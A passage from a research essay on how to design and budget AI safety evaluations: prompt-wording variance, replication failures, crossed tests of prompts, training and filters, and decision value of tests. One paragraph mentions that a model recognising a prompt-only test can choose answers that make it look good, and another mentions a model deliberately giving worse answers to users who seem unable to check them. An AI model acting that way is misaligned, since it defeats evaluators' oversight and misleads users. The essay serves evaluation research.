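We can't tell from counts of papers by topic whether testing effort goes to small, noisy effects, because a paper on defences, for example, could test a system prompt, a training method or a filter. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together grew from 18% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while interpretability fell from 56% to 33%. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also sorts evaluation papers by what they test for, with 34 on capabilities, 13 on autonomy, 11 on situational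 awareness and six on weapons.

The answer also depends on how one measures effort. Gupta and Tanwisuth collected 2.4 million answers for one study of system prompts, so counting answers would make prompt research look very large. Counting staff would probably show more effort going to training. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time employees "in some sense" work on adjusting models' outputs through training, mostly at large companies. But these people build structural interventions and may spend little time measuring them.

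Someone could settle this by drawing a random sample of safety papers and company reports, recording what each experiment changed, and adding up the graded answers, money and working hours spent on each kind of change. The count would have to separate rewordings from instruction changes, because the complaint is much more plausible for rewordings.

### What outsiders are able to test

If outside researchers do concentrate on prompts, limited access is a likely reason. They can change every word they send to a closed model, but they can't redo its safety training with a different method, edit its activations or, in most cases, turn off its filters.

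Prompt experiments are also cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira, two independent researchers, ran their whole experiment through the providers' public interfaces in two days. It cost about $120, or less than one cent per run.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, as OpenAI has done with GPT-4o. Customers start from the finished product, so fine-tuning can show how further training changes the model but not what the company's own safety training contributed. Outsiders who want to compare whole training methods have to use open-weight models, and the results may not apply to closed ones. Evertz and colleagues judged that 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed extended findings to other models without enough evidence.

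Even prompt tests become expensive when a study is large. Gupta and Tanwisuth say they tested the three proprietary models in their study on so few requests because of cost.

Models can also become unavailable before anyone repeats the work. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in its own study of prompt structure were no longer available in August 2026. Providers also update models without changing their names. When Evertz and colleagues ran the same kinds of attack on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack success rate was 4.6% on one and 16.1% on the other (h = 0.39). Of the 72 papers, 53 did not identify the model precisely enough to show which version they tested.

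A change in the surrounding service can have the same effect. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a replication of research on moral dilemmas, found that GPT-4o's refusal rate on the same prompt changed markedly between two dates, possibly because OpenAI had altered its filters. An outsider who tests one prompt in March and another in June could mistake such a change for a prompt effect.

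Another argument for testing with training does not depend on effect sizes. *When can we trust model evaluations?* points out that a model that recognises a prompt-only test can choose the answer that makes it look good. If evaluators can also train the model on the task, training penalises wrong answers, which makes it harder for the model to hide what it can do. This is a good reason for companies to give outside evaluators access to fine-tuning. Without that access, evaluators who follow the advice to move from prompts to training mostly have to switch from closed models to open ones.

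### Should effort follow effect size?

For many companies that build on someone else's model, the system prompt is the only practical way to change how the model behaves. They can add a filter or switch suppliers, but they can't retrain a closed model from scratch. If a better prompt would prevent ten harmful answers in every 100, it doesn't matter to them that retraining would prevent more. This is a good reason for them to test their own prompts on the models they use. It is a weaker reason to publish general advice about prompts, since the same instruction can help one model and harm another.

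Another reason to study wording is that attackers can keep rephrasing a request until one version works. As Heverin's results showed, the average success rate across variants is a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker. Testing a few handwritten paraphrases is also a poor guide, because a serious attacker can automate the search and use the result of each attempt to choose the next. Evaluators who study wording for this reason should report how often an attack succeeds within a given number of tries, and they can use the same measure to compare prompts, training and filters.

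A small average effect can also hide large failures. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested about 40 prompts per task on six embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. The typical standard deviation across prompts was 2% to 6% of the mean score, but it reached 30% to 45% for some combinations of model and task. These were not safety tests, but some models in the insider-trading scenario also did far worse with the published wording than with most other wordings. Henselmans and Libert conclude that evaluators probably need families of unpublished prompts rather than single published ones.

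Finding rare failures takes far more prompts than estimating an average. A tester needs about 3,000 unrelated prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. A study with five paraphrases of 100 requests would probably miss it.

Effect size also doesn't measure how common or serious a harm is. Yu and colleagues recommend combining severity with likelihood, but only 36 of their 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity. They cite estimates from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, in which sexual content accounts for 5.9% of requests and self-harm for 0.05%. Suppose one intervention reduces the rate of harmful answers to requests involving sexual content by ten percentage points, and another does the same for self-harm. Per million requests, the first would prevent about 5,900 harmful answers and the second about 50. The second would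 still prevent more harm if a harmful answer about self-harm were over 120 times as bad as one involving sexual content.

Whether a small effect is worth testing also depends on the cost of the test. A test that costs a few dollars can be worth running for an effect of two points, while a training run needs a larger expected benefit. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that developers who try even a small set of prompts can gain up to ten points at almost no cost. But besides paying for the model's answers, a prompt study needs someone to check that rewordings keep the meaning and that the grader is accurate, and to follow up false alarms.

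The best reply to the complaint is that wording checks protect every other measurement, including those of structural interventions. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* re-examined a finding about the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The main result disappeared when the same model received equivalent rewordings of the prompt. GPT-4o also tended not to engage with the question "Should I pull the lever?" According to the replication, this was because the question asks for advice, not because the model was making a moral judgement. A researcher who used only that wording before and after retraining could have mistaken a change in how the model handles advice for a change in its moral views.

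Zhang's results imply a similar risk for defences, whose measured benefit can depend on the grader's wording. Even a researcher who cares only about training therefore has to vary the wording, but needs only enough wordings to estimate how much the results vary.

### Results that do not replicate

The argument does not justify a general move away from prompts. The claim that prompt effects are small and noisy is false for many instruction changes, nobody has measured how evaluators divide their effort, and effect size alone is a poor guide to what to test. The argument is much stronger against studies that report an average prompt effect from one or two models, especially when the researchers chose the prompt after seeing the results.

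In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to reproduce five published prompt effects on six models, using 750 reasoning tasks they had checked by hand.

| Change to the prompt | Earlier claim | Result of the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to think step by step | 36% average improvement | No average improvement |
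| Give the model an expert role | Higher answer quality in 48.5% of cases | 1% improvement, not significant |
| Describe the user as very educated or very uneducated | Worse answers for uneducated users | No significant difference |
| Add an emotional appeal | 115% relative improvement | 1% improvement, not significant |
| Repeat the task | Gains of 2.5% to 2.9% | Significant gains only on the two Llama 3 models |

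The third of these changes is the most relevant to safety, because it tests whether a model deliberately gives worse answers to people who seem unable to check them. The replications used different tasks and mostly newer models, so some of the original effects may have been real on older models but disappeared in newer ones. Their disappearance would still be a problem for a developer who relied on them.

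Safety instructions can fail in the same way. In a preregistered experiment with groups of AI agents, *Alignment Backfire* (2026) tested an instruction that had increased the agents' protective language by more than 20% in a pilot. The instruction produced an increase that large in none of the four main combinations of model and language, where protective language ranged from 0.74 to 1.17 times the baseline. It did seem to affect other aspects of the agents' behaviour.

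Direct instructions have a better record than indirect cues such as emotional appeals. Cartagena and Teixeira's safety prompt helped all six models, and Refuse prompts made all 13 models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested more cautious than Answer prompts did. But the prompts raised discriminability in some models and lowered it in others.

Selective reporting makes weak effects look stronger. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) warned that researchers could easily try many prompts and report only the favourable results. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) calls one form of this "PARKing", adjusting prompts until they produce an outcome the researcher already had in mind. The claim of a 115% improvement from emotional appeals came from choosing the best of 11 appeals. Vaugrante and colleagues calculated from the original data that the average gain on the same tasks was 4.4%.

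Developers may also report scores from favorable prompts without intending to mislead anyone. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that most of the models they tested had published scores above the median score across plausible prompts. One model would move from fifth place to third if it used its best prompt while the others kept their defaults. Someone who could choose every model's prompt could put any of the six first.

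Readers can't detect this by looking at the final prompt. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026), a researcher reworded prompts for planning problems until GPT-4.1 solved eight out of ten with one version and three out of ten with another. The worse prompt was an ordinary request to reason step by step, and the better one told the model to narrate a story. With only ten problems, two equally good prompts chosen in advance would show a gap this large about 7% of the time by chance. The probability is higher when someone picks the extremes from a longer list.

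Research on structural interventions has the same weakness. Li and colleagues, for example, chose their steering strength using the same runs they used for testing. But rewording a prompt takes seconds, so researchers can try far more versions of a prompt than of a training method. If they moved to structural interventions, they would make fewer attempts but still have an incentive to publish the best one.

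A better remedy is to choose prompts using one set of questions, test them on another and publish the number of versions tried. The researcher can also ask a language model to paraphrase the final prompt and report the paraphrases' results next to the original's.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a stricter method. Researchers publish their prompts, settings and analysis in advance, then run the experiment on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't tune the prompt to that model.

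Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. In the other, models judged on which of two days people ate fewer calories, although on average there was no difference. Of the set-ups that produced a false effect on one model, 73.9% in the first task and 72.7% in the second failed to produce one on the next model. In the preregistered test, six out of seven failed.

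Many of the false effects in the food task may have been luck rather than successful manipulation, which makes the figure for that task less impressive. A set-up counted as producing a false effect if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. If every answer were a coin toss, about 69% of such results would disappear on the next model. The method would still stop a researcher from publishing either kind of false effect. Its main drawback for safety testing is that the result applies to the new model, while a company may need to know about the one its customers already use.

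## How to divide a testing budget

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 400 harmful requests under one wording of its system prompt, and 25% of the answers are harmful. With money left over, the evaluator could test more requests or more wordings. Which is better depends on whether the choice of requests or the choice of wording adds more error to the 25% estimate, and on what someone will do with the result.

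### More requests or more wordings

If the evaluator picks wordings and requests independently, the variances of the two errors add up. Without its terms for graders and interactions, Messing's error formula is then

variance ≈ σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(items)/N

for V wordings and N items. For a yes-or-no label, the item variance is about p(1 − p), here 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, or 1,875 in squared percentage points. Assume that the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 7 points, about what Zhang found for several models when rewording a grader's instructions. The standard error is then the square root of:

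- 49 + 1,875/400 = 53.7 with one wording and 400 requests, which gives 7.3 points
- 49 + 1,875/1,600 = 50.2 with one wording and 1,600 requests, which gives 7.1 points
- 49/5 + 1,875/400 = 14.5 with five wordings and 400 requests, which gives 3.8 points

With a single wording, the standard error stays above 7 points however many requests the evaluator adds.

An evaluator can test five wordings and still collect only 400 answers by assigning each request at random to one wording, with 80 requests per wording. The standard error is still 3.8 points. Running every request under all five wordings takes 2,000 answers. If half of the item variance comes from lasting differences between requests, the extra answers lower the standard error only to 3.6 points, but they also show which requests are safe under one wording and unsafe under another.

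Someone has to write each wording and check its meaning, so wordings cost more than answers. For a fixed budget, the best ratio is

V/N = (σ(wordings)/σ(items)) × √(cost per item / cost per wording)

In an invented example, each wording costs $20, each graded answer costs one cent, and the budget is $100. Testing one wording leaves enough money for 8,000 answers and gives a standard error of 7.0 points. Testing four wordings leaves enough for only 2,000 answers, but the standard error falls to 3.6 points, the lowest this budget allows.

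The calculation requires an estimate of the wording variance, and a small pilot gives only a rough one. If the scores from five wordings have a standard deviation of 7 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 4 to 20. That is precise enough to distinguish a serious problem from a negligible one, but not to choose the exact number of wordings.

Prompt wording is also not always the main source of error. On AILuminate, graders caused most of the error. Messing projected that using three graders and three wordings, instead of one of each, would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three graders and eight repeats would raise the cost to 120 times the original but reduce the standard error by only another 5%. MMLU has fixed answers, so it needs no grader. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of its variance and wordings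 for under 3%, so the best plan was to use all the available questions before adding wordings. For the same money, asking each question three times with one wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

Messing excluded one MMLU wording because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers ran on until the software cut them off. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%. One faulty paraphrase can therefore lead a tester to misallocate most of a budget.

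### Rates and rankings

Much of the wording error cancels when the evaluator compares two models under the same wordings. If a wording raises both models' harm rates by six points, the difference between them doesn't change. For two models that vary equally, the variance of the difference is

2σ²(wordings)(1 − r)/V + 2σ²(items)(1 − s)/N

where r is the correlation between the two models' rates across wordings, and s is the correlation between their results across items. The standard errors below use the same figures as before, with s = 0.5.

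| Wordings and requests | Rate of one model | Difference, r = 0.9 | Difference, r = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 400 requests | 7.3 points | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 1 wording, 1,600 requests | 7.1 points | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 5 wordings, 400 requests | 3.8 points | 2.6 points | 2.3 points |

If each model were tested with its own wording and requests, the standard error of the difference between them would be 10.4 points. Extra wordings help more than extra requests for anyone who needs a rate, such as a regulator with a limit on harmful answers. For ranking the two models, the better choice depends on r. Extra requests help more when the models react almost identically to wordings.

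That correlation is probably higher for different wordings of the grader's prompt than for different wordings of the prompts the models read, because a stricter grader is stricter on every model, while the same change to a model's prompt can affect different models in opposite ways. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in five forms, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. In the original English, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 7.6% of the requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 14.9%. In Chinese, the figures were 13.5% and 7.8%, which reversed the order of the two models. An evaluator who expects users in both languages needs to test both, even if the goal is only to rank the models.

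A grader that favours a particular model's style can also distort rankings. Adding items doesn't reduce this effect, because the grader brings the same preference to every item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) separated it from the other effects using 350,000 gradings of general answer quality. With one grader and 30 items, the smallest detectable difference between two systems ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, depending on the test. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points.

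Asking graders to pick the better of two answers, instead of scoring each one, almost removed the problem. But it introduced another, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answers came first. Evaluators can correct for this by showing every pair in both orders. A company still can't learn from a win rate how many harmful answers its customers will see, so this method is better for choosing between models than for deciding whether one is safe enough.

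### Testing the prompt, the training and the filter together

A company with a safety prompt, a round of safety training and a filter could test each one alone. A crossed design would test every combination, with each one on or off, which makes eight versions of the product. The attack success rates in this example are invented.

| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt, no training | 40% | 10% |
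| Prompt | 30% | 4% |
| Training | 20% | 5% |
| Prompt and training | 18% | 3% |

Alone, the prompt leaves 75% of the previously successful attacks working, the training 50% and the filter 25%. If two measures worked independently, these shares would multiply. Training and the filter together should then reduce the attack success rate to 40% × 0.5 × 0.25 = 5%, which is the observed rate.

If their effects were independent, the prompt and training together would let 15% of attacks succeed. They let 18% succeed, because training would have stopped some of the attacks that the prompt stops. The prompt and filter together let 4% succeed, compared with an expected 7.5%, so they reinforce each other. This could happen if the prompt included an instruction to answer in plain language, which would make harmful answers easier for the filter to recognise.

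Adding the percentage-point reductions instead would give the wrong answer. Training alone removes 20 points and the filter alone removes 30, but a rate of 40% cannot fall by 50 points.

Like retraining behind a filter, the prompt lowers attack success by fewer percentage points when other measures are in place. It lowers the rate by 10 points on its own, but by only two, from 5% to 3%, when added to training and a filter.

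Crossing the three measures uses answers efficiently. With 400 answers in each of the eight cells, each measure's average effect is based on 1,600 answers with the measure and 1,600 without it. Testing the measures one at a time against a shared control would split the same 3,200 answers into four arms of only 800.

Overlap and reinforcement are harder to detect than average effects. With 400 attacks per cell, and different attacks in each cell, the reinforcement between prompt and filter would only just reach significance, and the overlap between prompt and training could easily be due to chance. Detecting that overlap with 80% power would take about 2,900 attacks per cell. Using the same attacks in every cell reduces the number needed. The evaluator should also run harmless requests through all eight versions, because false refusals can overlap or accumulate too.

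### Which test to run next

A smaller standard error is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. For example, a company might refuse to release the earlier model, with its measured harm rate of 25%, unless the true rate is below 20%. With a standard error of 7.3 points and no other information, there is about a 25% chance that the true rate is below 20%. With five wordings and the same measured rate, the chance falls to about 9%, so the extra wordings make a wrong decision much less likely. If the limit were 50%, the model would pass either way, and the company would not need to pay for the extra wordings.

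The general rule is

value of a test = (chance that the result changes the decision × what is at stake) − cost

"What is at stake" means the gain from making the better decision. A noisy test can also turn a good decision into a bad one, and the evaluator has to subtract the loss this is expected to cause.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) models a company that runs, tests and repairs an AI agent. In this model, even a perfectly accurate test has no value if the company can't repair the agent or has fixed its repair schedule in advance. For the same reason, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a test before they build it.

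**A company that cannot retrain.** Suppose a company builds a product on someone else's closed model. It might face these choices, with invented figures:

| Test | Chance of changing the decision | Gain if it does | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new safety rule in the system prompt | 30% | $20,000 | $6,000 | $400 |
| A filter | 15% | $60,000 | $9,000 | $2,500 |
| Ten rewordings of the present prompt | 5% | $4,000 | $200 | $150 |
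| Two methods of retraining | 0% | – | $0 | $5,000 |

With $3,000 to spend, the company should test the rule and the filter. The retraining comparison might reveal the largest effect, but the company can't act on it. Testing rewordings separately would add little here. It would still make sense to write the new rule in several ways and divide the requests among them, so that the decision to adopt it doesn't depend on one phrasing.

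This company can also switch suppliers, so comparing models may be worthwhile. In Zhao and Lin's larger set of 100 paired tasks, GPT 6.2 Astra succeeded on 59.8% and Gemini 4 Neon on 59.3%. The interval for the gap runs from about −14 to +15 points. More tasks might eventually separate the two, but a breakdown by type of task is more useful than a more precise average. On the 42 tasks where some records were off limits, Astra scored 72.2% and Neon 10.3%. On the other 58, Neon scored 94.8% and Astra 50.9%. The choice therefore depends on whether the product will handle protected records.

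A company that trains its own models can act on results from every cell of the crossed design, so comparisons of training methods are worth far more to it than to a company that can't change how its models are trained. If a $500,000 experiment has a 10% chance of changing a training decision worth $20 million, its expected gain is $2 million. The company can first run cheaper versions on smaller models, but it must then judge whether the results will hold at full size.

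The best way to divide the budget also depends on how many failures engineers can fix. If they can fix only one of two failures before release, a test that shows which is worse is valuable. Zhang and Esposito suggest checking whether findings wait for someone to fix them. If they do, adding engineers will help more than adding tests. If engineers fix every problem as soon as it arrives, the company needs more information from tests.

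Old results lose value as the product changes. In Zhang and Esposito's model, the best interval between tests is approximately

h = √(2c / κq)

where c is the cost of a test, κ is the cost of uncertainty about the agent's reliability, and q is how fast that reliability drifts. If drift becomes four times as fast, the company should test twice as often. For an agent that conducts job interviews, they estimated that after about five weeks the uncertainty was as large as the biggest change seen after any software update. The figure is imprecise because it rests on 14 batches and a few sudden shifts.

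The same data show why a company should keep some of the same graders from one release to the next. Two human reviewers scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations apart. When the stricter one joined, the raw scores levelled off, although the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period.

A government agency that tests AI models may have to decide whether to warn the public, restrict a model or ask its maker for repairs. If a $200,000 test has a 1% chance of uncovering a weakness that could cause $500 million of damage, and the agency could prevent that damage, the expected gain is $5 million and the test is worth buying. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected gain is $50,000 and the test isn't worth it. Nobody can estimate such chances well, so the agency should state the break-even chance, which here is 0.04%.

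Limits and warnings depend more on rates and worst cases than on rankings, so the agency should spend more on wordings, graders and persistent attacks than a buyer choosing between two models. It also has good reason to ask for access with the filter off. If the model alone would answer most attacks, only the filter protects the public from them, and that finding could change what the agency demands. But the test has no safety value if neither the agency nor the company would act on any result.

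### Where the guidance disagrees

Official guidance leaves much of this open. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The document recommends weighing statistical power against cost and starting with small runs, but describes what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise as "an open question". It mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal tests and red-teaming, so safety evaluators have to adapt its advice.

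One disagreement concerns repeated runs. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US agency NIST, announced a draft on automated benchmarks and asked for comments by March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs and reworded prompts to be a basic requirement, because they think an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails different tasks each time, even if both have the same average. They use five runs per task themselves.

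Research on refusal gives support to both sides:

- *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, at several temperatures (settings for how much chance enters the choice of words). A single run matched the majority label for 92.5% of prompts, and the paper recommends at least three runs.
- *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) argues for many runs of the same prompts, because one or three runs at temperature zero can't show how often a model will fail in repeated use.
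- Zhou and colleagues repeated their original requests five times at temperature zero on two models. None of the 370 requests that had drawn a safe answer drew a harmful one on a repeat.

Repeating a request at temperature zero reveals little, but a product that runs at a higher temperature can give a harmful answer on the tenth attempt after nine safe ones. To estimate the average rate of harmful answers, evaluators should usually add new requests or wordings before adding repeats. They do need repeats to measure how often a particular dangerous request succeeds, and must run them at the temperature customers will use.

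Evaluators also disagree about whether to tune one prompt or average over many. The international guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to find settings that bring out a model's abilities, and 20% to 30% for the final score. This makes sense for estimating what a skilled misuser could get from a model, but it makes the final score on a small test less precise. With 400 questions and a rate of 25%, keeping 100 for the final score doubles the standard error from sampling questions, from 2.2 to 4.3 points. Messing recommends averaging over several wordings and graders, which better describes what ordinary users will encounter.

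Advice on reporting differs for a similar reason. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), on the reliability of models' answers, recommends reporting the share of questions a model gets right under every wording, under at least one wording, and on average across wordings. Zhou and colleagues argue that safety tests should count a request as unsafe if any wording produces a harmful answer. By that measure, 5.4% to 13.0% of requests, depending on the model, were unsafe even though their original form drew a safe answer. Testing about three of the five forms found 85% of the unsafe requests that all five found.

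That 85% doesn't mean three wordings find most of a model's weaknesses, because a sixth form could reveal more. Each new wording also gives the grader another chance to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly marked 1% of safe answers as harmful, independently each time, four extra forms would make about 4% of safe requests look unsafe. Zhou and colleagues' repeated runs don't rule this out, since they used the same wording each time. A safety report should give both the average and the any-wording share, and state how many wordings were used. People should also check the answers that made a request count as unsafe.

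Adaptive testing uses early results to decide how to spend the rest of a budget. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) optimises how a fixed number of gradings is divided among answers, because graders are more consistent on some answers than on others. Suppose a grader always gives the same label to 300 of 400 answers but varies on the other 100. Grading those 100 again removes as much noise as grading all 400 again, with a quarter of the gradings. The evaluator first has to find out which answers get inconsistent labels. The evaluator also has to set the stopping rule in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the measured harm rate falls below the limit will eventually pass some models that should have failed.
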